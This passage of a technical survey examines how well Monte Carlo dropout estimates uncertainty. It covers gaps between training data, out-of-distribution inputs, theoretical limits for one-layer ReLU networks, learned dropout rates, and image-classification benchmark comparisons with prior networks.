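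| Gaussian process | RBF kernel | Probability near 0.5, high uncertainty |
| Dirichlet process mixture | Model of the joint distribution of inputs and classes | High uncertainty; probability near 0.5 with little data, drifting towards 1 with more |

All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where training data was plentiful, so calibration on familiar inputs did not reveal the failure. For dropout, a mean near 1 with a standard deviation near 0 means that all passes agree, as in the first row of the earlier table. The geometry probably makes this worse than in the two-cluster problem, where the decision boundary and the band of uncertainty around it extend to infinity. The boundaries between rings are circles, so points far enough away in any direction lie well outside them.

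The networks' class probabilities are less wrong than they seem. In both datasets one class spreads further out than the other, so nearly every point that the data-generating process produced at a very large radius would belong to that class. In the tails of dataset B, the networks' probabilities almost matched the true ones, while the Gaussian process was underconfident. The networks happened to extrapolate correctly there, but their outputs give no sign that they are extrapolating.

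Changing dropout's settings did not fix the problem. Rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gave similar results, as did 50 or 500 passes. Some configurations produced higher uncertainty on OOD inputs, but these were mainly small networks that also performed worst on familiar data. Grefsrud and colleagues then replaced the ReLUs with tanh units, whose bounded output keeps the logits from growing without limit. Average probabilities levelled off at around 0.8 instead of 1, but dropout's uncertainty still did not clearly rise with distance. The uncertainty of both kinds of ensemble did rise on dataset B with 1,000 or more training points, but not on dataset A.

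In a final test, both classes had the same distribution, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Dropout and both kinds of ensemble produced OOD probabilities that varied greatly with the direction and the training settings. Evidential deep learning could give 0.5, but with an uncertainty close to zero. The Gaussian process, which could be trained on at most 2,000 points, also gave about 0.5, but fitting its kernel to the data drove the prior variance towards zero, and the standard deviation fell with it. Its predictive entropy was therefore near its maximum even though its standard deviation indicated almost no uncertainty about the probability. Only the Dirichlet process mixture gave a probability near 0.5 with a high standard deviation, about 0.29, which is the value for a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

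## Monte Carlo dropout in regression between and beyond the training data

In regression, a network predicts a number, so it needs no softmax, and MC dropout's uncertainty is the variance of the predictions across passes. Regression also removes a complication of the two-cluster classification problem, where dropout was uncertain midway between the clusters because the decision boundary ran there. Regression has no decision boundary, so any rise in uncertainty between two clusters of data comes from the lack of data there.

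### A gap in one dimension and a hole in two

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared dropout with two Bayesian reference models on artificial data. Their one-dimensional data came from

$$f(x) = \sin(4x) + r_0 + r_1 x + (r_2 + \tfrac{1}{2})x^2,$$

with $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They left out all inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 and trained on 15, 50 or 150 points, to which they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs and a dropout rate of 0.15 in both. One reference was a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. The other was a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of tanh units, whose weights they sampled with a self-tuning version of HMC.

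Both reference models had narrow 95% intervals on the training data and wider ones in the gap and outside the data's range. Dropout's intervals had about the same width everywhere. More data improved the predictions of all three models but did not change this pattern. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the noise to 0.2, dropout's intervals widened, but by similar amounts on the data and in the gap.

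Their conclusion makes the stronger claim that dropout sometimes gave lower uncertainty away from the training data than on it, the opposite of both references. They give no figures for this, and the results they describe in detail show a nearly constant variance, so that finding is better supported.

The two-dimensional task was a smooth surface with fast ripples at its centre, and all the training points lay outside a circle around the ripples. To get a similar fit on the training data, Djupskås and colleagues gave the Gaussian process 500 points and the dropout network, now with 124 units per layer, 10,000. The Gaussian process had a higher variance inside the circle, while dropout's variance stayed constant even though its errors there were large.

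Retraining the one-dimensional network from four random starts changed its predictions considerably, with mean squared errors between 0.14 and 0.33, but the variance stayed flat each time. Pooling predictions from several runs gave a profile closer to the references, because separate runs differ most where data is scarce, while the passes of a single run all use the same trained weights. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) likewise lists correlation between dropout samples as a limit on the diversity of the functions they represent.

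The comparison is weakened because neither reference is the exact posterior of the dropout network. One uses tanh units instead of ReLUs, and the other uses an RBF kernel, whose variance rises away from the data by construction. The difference in the gap could therefore come partly from differences between the models and not from dropout's approximation. Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method outright.

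*Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) compares dropout with a deep ensemble on predicted particle paths. Here also, dropout's uncertainty was flatter than the ensemble's. It was higher where the ensemble was fairly certain and lower where the ensemble was most uncertain. Dropout's uncertainty still varied, however, and an ensemble is not a true posterior either.

### Why one hidden layer cannot produce a peak

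For the simplest networks there is a proof that dropout cannot be more uncertain in a gap than on both sides of it. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, considered a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and dropout on the hidden units only. Its output is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i\, m_i\, \psi(a_i(x)), \qquad a_i(x) = u_i \cdot x + v_i, \qquad \psi(a) = \max(a, 0).$$

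The mask $m_i$ is 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 with probability $p$, the dropout rate. After training, the masks are the only random quantities in this formula. They are independent, and each has variance $p(1-p)$, so the variances of the terms add up:

$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)] = p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2\, \psi(a_i(x))^2 .$$

The square of a ReLU is convex because it is zero for negative $a$ and a rising parabola for positive $a$. Since $a_i$ is affine in $x$, each squared ReLU is also convex in $x$, and so is a sum of them with non-negative weights. On a straight segment, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its two end values, so the variance between two clusters is at most the larger of the variances at the clusters.

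Suppose the training data lies at −1 and 1, and the network has two hidden units that compute $\max(x, 0)$ and $\max(-x, 0)$, with output weights of 1 and a keep probability of 0.5. The formula then gives a variance of $0.25x^2$.

| Input $x$ | Possible outputs of a pass | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 or 2 | 1.00 |
| −1 (data) | 0 or 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 (midway) | always 0 | 0 |
| 1 (data) | 0 or 1 | 0.25 |
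| 2 | 0 or 2 | 1.00 |

Midway between the data points, both units output zero, so dropping either one doesn't change the prediction. The estimated uncertainty is therefore lowest at the point in the gap farthest from the data. Many implementations divide the surviving units' outputs by the keep probability, which would multiply every variance in the table by four and leave the shape unchanged.

This is one way uncertainty can be lower away from the data than on it, as Djupskås and colleagues reported. The theorem does not cover their networks, which had two hidden layers, so it does not prove that the same thing happened there.

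The restriction is severe when a network fits its data well. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.1 everywhere between them. A better optimiser, regulariser or prior cannot remove this limit, because it holds for every setting of the weights.

Foong and colleagues checked this by fitting the network's variance directly to that of a Gaussian process, instead of training the network as usual. The data formed two clusters in one dimension, and the Gaussian process's variance peaked in the gap between them. The closest fit from a one-layer network of 50 units was convex and almost constant, too low in the gap and too high outside it. A flat line is roughly the closest a convex function can get to a peak, and it resembles the profiles in the 2025 study.

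### Assumptions that fail in ordinary practice

The proof works for any activation function whose square is convex, such as a leaky ReLU, but not for tanh, whose square levels off. If the two units in the example are $\tanh(2(x+1))$ and $\tanh(2(x-1))$ instead, the variance is 0.25 at the data and 0.46 midway between them, so the variance of a one-layer tanh network can peak between the training points.

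The proof also requires the random output weights of different hidden units to be independent, as they are when each unit has its own mask. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative. In an earlier workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) fixed the input weights of a one-layer ReLU network and computed the exact Bayesian posterior over its output weights, including their correlations. Uncertainty rose in the gap, so fixing the input weights is not enough to remove the peak. With independent output weights, uncertainty had the convex shape that the proof requires.

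Some networks also apply dropout to their inputs. Their variance need not be convex, but Foong and colleagues proved a weaker limit for networks with one hidden layer: if a set of points surrounds the origin, the variance at the origin cannot exceed the largest variance in that set. This matters because people commonly shift their data to have a mean of zero, which can put the origin inside a gap.

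Input dropout causes a separate problem in networks of any depth. With a single input variable and a dropout rate $p$, a fraction $p$ of the passes drop that variable, and each of those passes gives a constant output. Foong and colleagues showed that if the standard deviation is below $\varepsilon$ at two points, the mean predictions there can differ by at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{2/p}$. For $p = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this limit is 0.89, so the network cannot predict 0 at one point and 2 at another with a standard deviation below 0.1 at both. With many input variables the limit becomes very weak, except between points that differ in only one of them.

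For classifiers, the theorem applies to the variance of each logit but not to the variance of the class probabilities, because the softmax is applied afterwards. It is also less useful for high-dimensional inputs such as photographs, because a new input rarely lies on a line segment between training points. The theorem assumes that the network has only one hidden layer, and this assumption fails more often than any other.

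### What deeper networks can represent

This restriction does not apply to networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that for any continuous function $g$ and any continuous non-negative function $h$ on a closed, bounded region, some such ReLU network with dropout has a mean within any chosen error of $g$ and a variance within the same error of $h$. The result holds for every dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1, as long as the inputs are not dropped.

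The construction has three steps:

1. Put two units with the same activation $a(x)$ in the second hidden layer, and give them output weights of 1 and −1. When the masks keep both units or drop both, they contribute nothing. Otherwise they contribute $\psi(a)$ or $-\psi(a)$. Their average contribution is zero and, for a given $a$, its variance is $2p(1-p)\,\psi(a)^2$.
2. Use the first hidden layer to make $a(x)$ close to $\sqrt{h(x)/(2p(1-p))}$, so that the variance is close to $h(x)$. Many copies of each first-layer unit, each with a small weight, average out the noise from the first layer's own masks.
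3. Produce the mean with a further group of $I$ identical units in the second layer. The noise they add is proportional to $1/I$, so a large group adds almost none.

Suppose the dropout rate is 0.5 and the variance should be 0.01 at the data points −1 and 1, but 1 midway between them. The activation then has to be 0.14 at $x = \pm 1$ and 1.41 at $x = 0$. A one-layer network cannot produce this activation, because its $a(x)$ is affine and so cannot be higher in the middle than at both ends. In a two-layer network, a layer of ReLUs can compute $a(x) = 1.41 - 1.27|x|$, which has the required values.

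This theorem is evidence against one explanation of the flat profiles. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes them to dropout's fixed random mask, which it describes as imposing a rigid structure on the uncertainty. This explanation is correct for a one-layer ReLU network. But two layers can represent any continuous variance profile with the same kind of mask, so in deeper networks the flat profiles must also depend on the weights learned in training.

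### Trained networks and the exact posterior

Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so convexity alone does not show that dropout is wrong. If the exact posterior of a ReLU network had a convex variance too, dropout would be approximating it correctly. Foong and colleagues therefore compared dropout with references that used the same kind of network and the same prior. The 2025 study made no such comparison.

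The experiment compared dropout with two reference methods on two clusters of data in the plane, centred on (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The first was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with 250,000 samples for a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs. The second was the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide version of that network. Their results were almost indistinguishable, with much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Dropout, with a rate of 0.05 and 500 passes, gave uncertainty as low between the clusters as near the data. Since the references share the network's structure and prior, the dropout approximation is the likely cause of this overconfidence.

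This is compatible with D'Angelo and Henning's finding that the spread of an infinitely wide ReLU network does not follow the distribution of the data. Uncertainty can rise between two clusters and still fail to track the data over the rest of the plane.

To test deeper networks, Foong and colleagues defined an overconfidence ratio,

$$\gamma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{V}_{\mathrm{GP}}[f(x)]}{\mathbb{V}_{q}[f(x)]}},$$

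where the numerator is the variance of the infinite-width Gaussian process and the denominator that of the approximation. A ratio of 10 means that the approximation's standard deviation is ten times too small. They computed it at 300 points along the line through the two clusters, for networks of up to ten hidden layers. Between the clusters, dropout was often overconfident by a factor of about ten. At the clusters it was somewhat underconfident. More layers did not help.

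The size of the error depended on the prior. With a second prior, which allowed less variation in the function, dropout was less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data, especially in the deeper networks. HMC was practical only for one and two hidden layers, so deeper networks were compared only with the Gaussian process, which is the infinite-width limit and may differ from a network with 50 units per layer. In a separate test with five-dimensional inputs and three hidden layers, dropout again gave too little uncertainty between clusters, or gave as much uncertainty at the data as between clusters.

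Foong and colleagues tested whether training had missed a good solution only because it started far from one. They first fitted a two-layer network's mean and variance to those of a reference whose variance peaks in the gap. They then gradually replaced this objective with the ordinary dropout objective and trained on that alone for another 100,000 steps. The final network lacked the raised uncertainty in the gap. Training had moved away from a good solution that the network could represent, so the objective must be at least partly responsible.

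The workshop paper suggests a reason for this in networks with independent Gaussian weights. A function can vary in the gap and still fit the data on both sides only if changes in one weight compensate for changes in another. Independent weights cannot vary together in this way, so variation that raises uncertainty in the gap also worsens the fit to the data, which the objective penalises. Dropout masks are also independent, so the same reasoning plausibly applies to them.

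Some trained deep networks do become more uncertain in gaps between training data. Gal and Ghahramani removed segments from a series of solar irradiance measurements and trained a dropout network with five hidden ReLU layers on the rest. The network's uncertainty increased over the missing segments, but it was still overconfident. They expected some overconfidence because variational methods underestimate model uncertainty unless their family of distributions contains the true posterior. The Gaussian process used for comparison had wider intervals, which were too wide for the true function.

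*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) is also more favourable to depth. In its example with independent Gaussian weights, a one-layer network had little uncertainty in the gap, while a three-layer network had significantly more, though still less than HMC. That experiment did not use dropout, but together with the solar irradiance result it shows that some deep approximate networks can respond to gaps. The evidence suggests that they often respond too weakly, by an amount that depends on the data, the prior and the training.

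### Beyond the range of the data

Convexity does not prevent uncertainty from rising outside the data. In the worked example the variance grows from 0.25 at $x = 1$ to 1 at $x = 2$, and to 25 at $x = 10$. More generally, the output of a ReLU network is eventually affine along a ray, like the logits of a classifier, so far enough out the prediction under mask $m$ is $r s_m + a_m$ at distance $r$. Across masks, the variance is

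$$r^2\,\mathbb{V}[s_m] + 2r\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_m, a_m) + \mathbb{V}[a_m] .$$

If the slopes $s_m$ differ between masks, the standard deviation eventually grows in proportion to distance, whereas a classifier's uncertainty levels off.

This growth does not indicate where the training data ended. In the example, the variance is $0.25x^2$ whether the training points that produced these weights lay at ±1 or at ±5. The average prediction and the standard deviation are both $0.5|x|$, so the uncertainty relative to the size of the prediction is the same at every distance.

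The formula describes behaviour far from the training data, whereas Djupskås and colleagues found flat uncertainty close to it. It is unclear how far beyond the data they tested, because they report sampling inputs from −1.3 to 1.3 but list −1 to −0.5 and 0.5 to 1 as the regions outside the training data.

Tanh networks behave differently far from the training data because each unit's output stays between −1 and 1. With one hidden layer, the variance cannot exceed $p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2$. For the two tanh units above, this limit is 0.5, only slightly more than the variance of 0.46 in the gap. Gal and Ghahramani tested both activations by extrapolating carbon dioxide measurements. They expected the choice to affect the uncertainty because it changes the kernel of the corresponding Gaussian process. Choosing an activation for its accuracy therefore also affects how the uncertainty extrapolates.

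### Consequences for benchmarks and active learning

Common regression benchmarks hardly test uncertainty in gaps between training points, because they choose test points at random from the whole dataset and most of these points lie near training data. In their workshop paper, Foong and colleagues built a harder version from the same public datasets. They sorted the examples by one input variable at a time, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. Networks with independent Gaussian weights did well on the usual random splits but failed badly on the new splits of the energy and naval propulsion datasets. The comparison did not include dropout.

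Foong and colleagues later tested dropout on the naval data in an active learning experiment. The dataset has 11,934 examples with 14 input variables. They began with five random examples and added 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the example with the highest predicted variance and retraining. For comparison, they also added examples at random. The table gives the root mean squared error on test data, averaged over 20 runs. A model that always predicts zero would score about 1.

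| Model and selection | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, by uncertainty | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Dropout, by uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The Gaussian process in each column is again the infinite-width limit of that column's network. Selecting by the Gaussian process's uncertainty reduced the error by a factor of three or more. Selecting by dropout's uncertainty tripled the error with one hidden layer, reduced it by about 10% with three, and made no clear difference with two or four.

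The one-layer dropout network selected no points from many of the clusters in the data. Convexity is only part of the reason, since the network sometimes chose points near the centre, where a convex variance might be expected to be low. Foong and colleagues suggest that the variance had its minimum elsewhere or formed a long valley. They traced the missed clusters mainly to dropout's uncertainty, which stayed high in clusters that had already been sampled heavily, so the network kept selecting points from them for labelling.

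## Whether dropout uncertainty shrinks as data accumulates

An active learner needs its uncertainty about a region to fall once it has labels from there, but dropout's uncertainty did not fall in the naval propulsion experiment. Ian Osband had raised a more general objection in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. He argued that model uncertainty should fall as observations accumulate, but that with a fixed dropout rate, the spread of predictions across forward passes does not necessarily shrink.

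### Copying every observation ten times

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state as a lemma that dropout uncertainty need not shrink as data accumulates. Suppose training minimises the loss, averaged over the data and the dropout masks, plus a fixed penalty on the weights. Copying the whole dataset ten times doesn't change that average, so the best weights and the distribution of predictions across dropout passes stay the same. The lemma holds for any architecture and any loss. Osband and colleagues call it somewhat contrived, but it means that a system's dropout uncertainty doesn't reflect how many times it has seen the same data.

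Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, extended and corrected a linear example from Osband's workshop paper. The model has no inputs and estimates a single number as a sum of $K$ weights, $f = \sum_k m_k w_k$, with masks $m_k$ and dropout rate $p$ as before. If the $N$ observations have mean $\bar y$ and variance $s^2$, the average squared error is

$$\Big((1-p)\sum_k w_k - \bar y\Big)^2 + p(1-p)\sum_k w_k^2 + s^2 .$$

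The middle term is the variance across masks. For a given sum of weights it is smallest when all the weights are equal, so training gives each of them the value $w = \bar y/(K(1-p)+p)$, and

$$\mathbb{V}[f] = \frac{K p(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{(K(1-p)+p)^2} .$$

This formula does not depend on $N$ or $s^2$. With 500 weights, a dropout rate of 0.2 and observations averaging 10, the variance is 0.050 regardless of the amount of data.

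To compute the exact posterior, suppose the noise has variance 1 and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 0.2, so that the sum of the weights has prior variance 100. After $N$ observations, the variance of the sum is $1/(0.01 + N)$, which is 0.100 for ten observations and 0.010 for the 100 observations made by copying each one ten times. Dropout's variance of 0.050 is too low for the original ten and too high for the 100. The exact calculation treats the copies as independent measurements, which would be wrong if someone had just duplicated a file.

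The lemma assumes that the weight penalty stays fixed relative to the average loss. In the Bayesian derivation of dropout, the penalty shrinks relative to the average loss as data accumulates, because the prior counts only once regardless of the number of observations. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, gives a weight-decay coefficient proportional to $1/N$, so ten copies of the data reduce it tenfold. In the example, the penalty adds $5/N$ to the denominator of $w$. The variance then rises slightly with more data, from 0.0498 with ten observations to 0.0499 with a hundred, because a weaker penalty allows larger weights.

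### What the spread records about an unfamiliar input

An OOD input is an extreme case of an input with little data nearby, so the same arithmetic applies. For example, a linear model might have a separate weight for each of three kinds of input, A, B and C. The noise and the prior on each weight both have variance 1, and every observation equals 1. With weight decay as in Gal's derivation, a kind of input with $n$ observations gets the weight $n/(n+1)$, and the variance of its prediction across dropout masks is $p(1-p)$ times the square of that weight.

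| Input | Observations | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Dropout ranks the three inputs by uncertainty in exactly the wrong order. Its uncertainty is lowest for C, which never occurred in training, because weight decay reduces the unused weight to zero, and dropping a zero weight doesn't change the output.

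Real networks share weights between inputs, so an unfamiliar image will still activate many units, and the predictions for it may well vary between dropout passes. But the amount of variation depends on the dropout rate and the size of the weights and activations, none of which measures how many training examples are near the image.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) takes the opposite view. It describes dropout as an implicit bootstrap, a method that refits a model to random resamples of its data, and argues that OOD detection works well because unfamiliar inputs rely on a broader set of parameters, so they are more sensitive to losing some. That may hold in some networks. But the bootstrap analogy fails on whether uncertainty shrinks with more data, because the variance of a bootstrapped average falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of data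 points, while the variance across dropout masks with a fixed rate does not.

### Dependence on the rate and the architecture

Verdoja and Kyrki tested their formula by training the 500-weight model on two sets of 3,200 random numbers. Both sets had a mean of 10, but one had a standard deviation of 1 and the other had a standard deviation of 10. They estimated each variance from a million passes.

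| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the data | Predicted variance | Measured variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 |

They attribute the differences between prediction and measurement to sampling noise, but a million passes should leave an error of well under 1%. More likely, training had not made the weights fully equal, which raises the dropout variance, and noisier data made them less equal. The dropout rate affects this variance much more than noise in the data does. Raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 roughly quadrupled the dropout variance, while a hundredfold increase in the variance of the data raised it by at most a third.

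In the formula, the variance also depends on the number of units. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the variance is 0.50 with 50 weights, 0.050 with 500 and 0.005 with 5,000. Widening this model therefore reduces its uncertainty without any additional learning.

For a more realistic case, Verdoja and Kyrki trained a small nonlinear network with one input and one output on 32,000 samples. When the target was a constant plus noise, the result depended on whether the last layer had a bias, a learned constant that dropout does not affect. With a bias, the other weights went to zero and the variance vanished. Without one, the variance was the same at every input and grew with the dropout rate. On noise-free curves, the uncertainty was larger wherever the output was larger, as the factor $\bar y^2$ in the formula suggests. They recommend applying dropout only to the inner layers when outputs vary widely,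 since later nonlinear layers can weaken this effect. None of these experiments varied the amount of data, so their claim that it has no influence rests only on the linear formula.

Other researchers found the same sensitivity to the dropout rate in practice. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that a rate of 0.1 worked best for every architecture it trained on CIFAR-10 but performed badly for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, where the experiments used 0.05. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, found that dropout's uncertainty was unstable when the rate, the length of training or the number of parameters changed. Dropout had difficulty detecting OOD inputs across all these changes.

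People often choose the dropout rate for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a grid search in which accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and uses 12.5% because it gave the highest accuracy. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) draws its test-time masks at the training rate and treats the variance in predictions across them as model uncertainty. Accuracy depends mainly on the average prediction, so a rate that maximises accuracy can still make the predictions vary too much or too little.

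### Whether the procedure is Bayesian

Some critics conclude that MC dropout does not approximate a posterior at all. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) tested it on a regression problem whose posterior has an exact formula. The true function was a sum of ten radial basis functions with regularly spaced centres, weighted by draws from a standard normal distribution. The researchers gave every method the standard deviation of the Gaussian observation noise, which was 0.25.

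Each of ten weights is either dropped or kept, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so the dropout posterior consists of 1,024 functions. None of them was the true function, so the true function had probability zero under the dropout posterior. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout posterior was infinite, while Gaussian approximations had divergences between 0.84 and 4.25, including 3.19 for one with independent weights.

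Any finite set of functions has an infinite divergence from a continuous posterior. This is true even of a million draws from the posterior itself, which would give excellent predictions. The infinite value is therefore weak evidence about whether dropout's variance is too large or too small.

Le Folgoc and colleagues make a better argument from the positions of the 1,024 functions. Each function uses the same learned weight vector with some entries set to zero, so the data can move the functions only by changing that vector. The dropout posterior has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one. They suggest that dropout is better understood as a different model, in which each weight has a random on-off switch. The training data determine the weights, but test-time predictions draw the switches from their prior. This would explain Osband's observation, since the randomness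 in the passes comes entirely from switches that the data never update.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a technical fault in the variational interpretation of dropout. The KL term in the objective compares $q$, dropout's distribution over weights, with the prior. Dropout puts all its probability on isolated weight settings, and a Gaussian prior gives each of them a probability of zero, so the divergence is undefined. Gal and Ghahramani had avoided this by replacing the isolated points with very narrow Gaussians, and Gal's thesis offered a discrete prior as an alternative. Hron and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, both repairs lead to the same limiting objective after a term that grows to infinity is subtracted.

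This repair preserves the training procedure because the gradients for the weights stay the same. But it loses the usual guarantee that the objective is a bound on the probability of the data under the model, so Hron and colleagues warn that using this objective to choose the prior's settings may work badly. Ghahramani also co-authored the 2016 paper with Gal that proposed MC dropout, so the criticism came partly from the method's proponents.

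### Fitting the rate to the data

The main reply to Osband is that the dropout rate should not be fixed. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) concede the problem: at a fixed rate, a network can reduce its model uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. They treat the rate of each layer as one more parameter of $q$ and minimise

$$\text{average loss} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\left(\frac{\ell^2(1-p_l)}{2}\lVert M_l\rVert^2 - K_l\,h(p_l)\right), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

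Here $M_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, $K_l$ is the number of units that its masks act on, and $\ell$ is a setting of the prior. The function $h$ is largest at 0.5, so the last term pushes the rate up, especially in wide layers. The average loss usually pushes it down, because random masks make predictions worse. As $N$ grows, the loss outweighs the other terms and the rate falls.

Gradient descent cannot adjust the rate through masks that are exactly 0 or 1. Gal and colleagues therefore draw a uniform random number $u$ and multiply each unit's output by $1-z$, where

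$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\Big(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\Big)\right).$$

With the temperature $t$ at 0.1, $z$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it changes smoothly with $p$. The method is named after the Concrete distribution, which $z$ follows.

This answers Osband's objection in the limit. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best rate goes to zero as data accumulate, provided every input variable varies or is at least sometimes non-zero, and the approximate posterior shrinks to a point. How fast this happens is another matter. Minimising the objective exactly for the 500-weight model, with the same noise and prior as before, gives these values:

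| Observations | Learned rate | Dropout variance | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.196 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.184 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.120 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.00001 |

With Concrete Dropout, the variance falls as data accumulates, but at the wrong rate. It is about 180 times too high at 10,000 observations and more than 20,000 times too low at 100,000. Osband and colleagues point out that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee about its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact inference.

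In Gal and colleagues' experiments, the learned dropout rates also fell slowly at first. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs on noisy samples of a straight line. The rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten points and still between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Model uncertainty on test inputs from the training distribution fell steadily, as it should. On MNIST, the rates of the first two layers reached zero with enough data, and accuracy was 98.6%, the same as with hand-tuned rates.

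Learning the dropout rate is useful mainly because it removes the need to search for one. In a network that labels each pixel of a road scene, learned rates raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 67.2% to 67.4% and improved calibration. Rates that started anywhere between 0.05 and 0.5 converged to similar values.

Fitting the dropout rate can also give a poor value. In his thesis, Gal compared the variational objective with the test log-likelihood at a range of rates. The two agreed well when the assumed observation noise was low. When it was higher, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than without dropout, although 0.5 gave worse test results. The two agreed again with a thousand times as much data, which suggests that the $h$ term had been too strong for the smaller dataset. Gal also considered that the rate may be part of the model rather than the approximation,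 which would make it unsound to compare objectives at different rates.

The more serious limit for OOD inputs is that each layer has one dropout rate for all inputs. In the example with A, B and C, lowering a shared rate multiplies every dropout variance by the same factor, so C still has the lowest. A thousand more observations of A would also reduce the uncertainty about B, with no new information about B. Even a separate rate for each weight would not help with C, because its weight is zero. The convexity theorem for one-layer ReLU networks also holds at every rate, so a learned rate cannot produce a peak in uncertainty between training points.

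*Rate-In* (2024) instead adjusts dropout rates at inference time, based on how much information each layer loses when some of its units are dropped. On synthetic data, its uncertainty intervals were narrower and more stable as noise increased than those of dropout at a constant rate of 0.10. Narrower intervals help where the constant rate overestimates uncertainty, but the usual complaint about dropout on unfamiliar inputs is that its intervals are already too narrow.

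## Both methods on image classification benchmarks

Benchmarks on photographs show how MC dropout behaves in networks of a practical size, and researchers have tested prior networks on the same pairs of datasets. Unlike a plot of two clusters, these benchmarks can't show exactly where the training data ends. Two direct comparisons, from 2018 and 2020, used networks that are now old and got conflicting results on how well a prior network trained on CIFAR-10 detects images from other datasets.

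### The 2018 results

Malinin and Gales compared a plain CIFAR-10 classifier, the same classifier with MC dropout, and a prior network. All three used VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers. The OOD images came from SVHN (photographs of house numbers), LSUN (photographs of scenes), TinyImageNet (small photographs of objects) and CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| OOD test set | Plain, predictive entropy | Dropout, predictive entropy | Dropout, mutual information | Prior network, predictive entropy | Prior network, differential entropy |
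|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 90.8 | 90.6 | 83.7 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| LSUN | 91.4 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 88.7 | 89.2 | 86.9 | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 85.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |

The prior network had the highest score on every dataset. It gave a random in-distribution image a higher uncertainty score than a random SVHN house number in 1.5% of pairs, compared with 9.2% for the plain classifier. Its CIFAR-100 score is less impressive because it had trained on other CIFAR-100 images as its examples of OOD data.

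With predictive entropy, dropout stayed within half a percentage point of the plain classifier on all four datasets. With mutual information, it was worse than the plain classifier on all four, by seven points on SVHN. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the passes from the predictive entropy, so on SVHN this subtraction removed information that helped to detect the house numbers. For many of these images, each pass probably spread its probability over the same few classes, which gives high entropy but little disagreement between passes. A plain classifier can spread its probability in the same way, which may be why dropout's extra passes made little difference.

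The order reversed when the networks were trained on SVHN. Dropout's mutual information scored between 95.4 and 97.1 on the four OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 replacing SVHN, while the plain network's entropy scored between 93.4 and 94.2. The prior network scored at least 99.8 on all of them. Dropout can improve detection, but whether it does, and which measure works best, depends on the training set.

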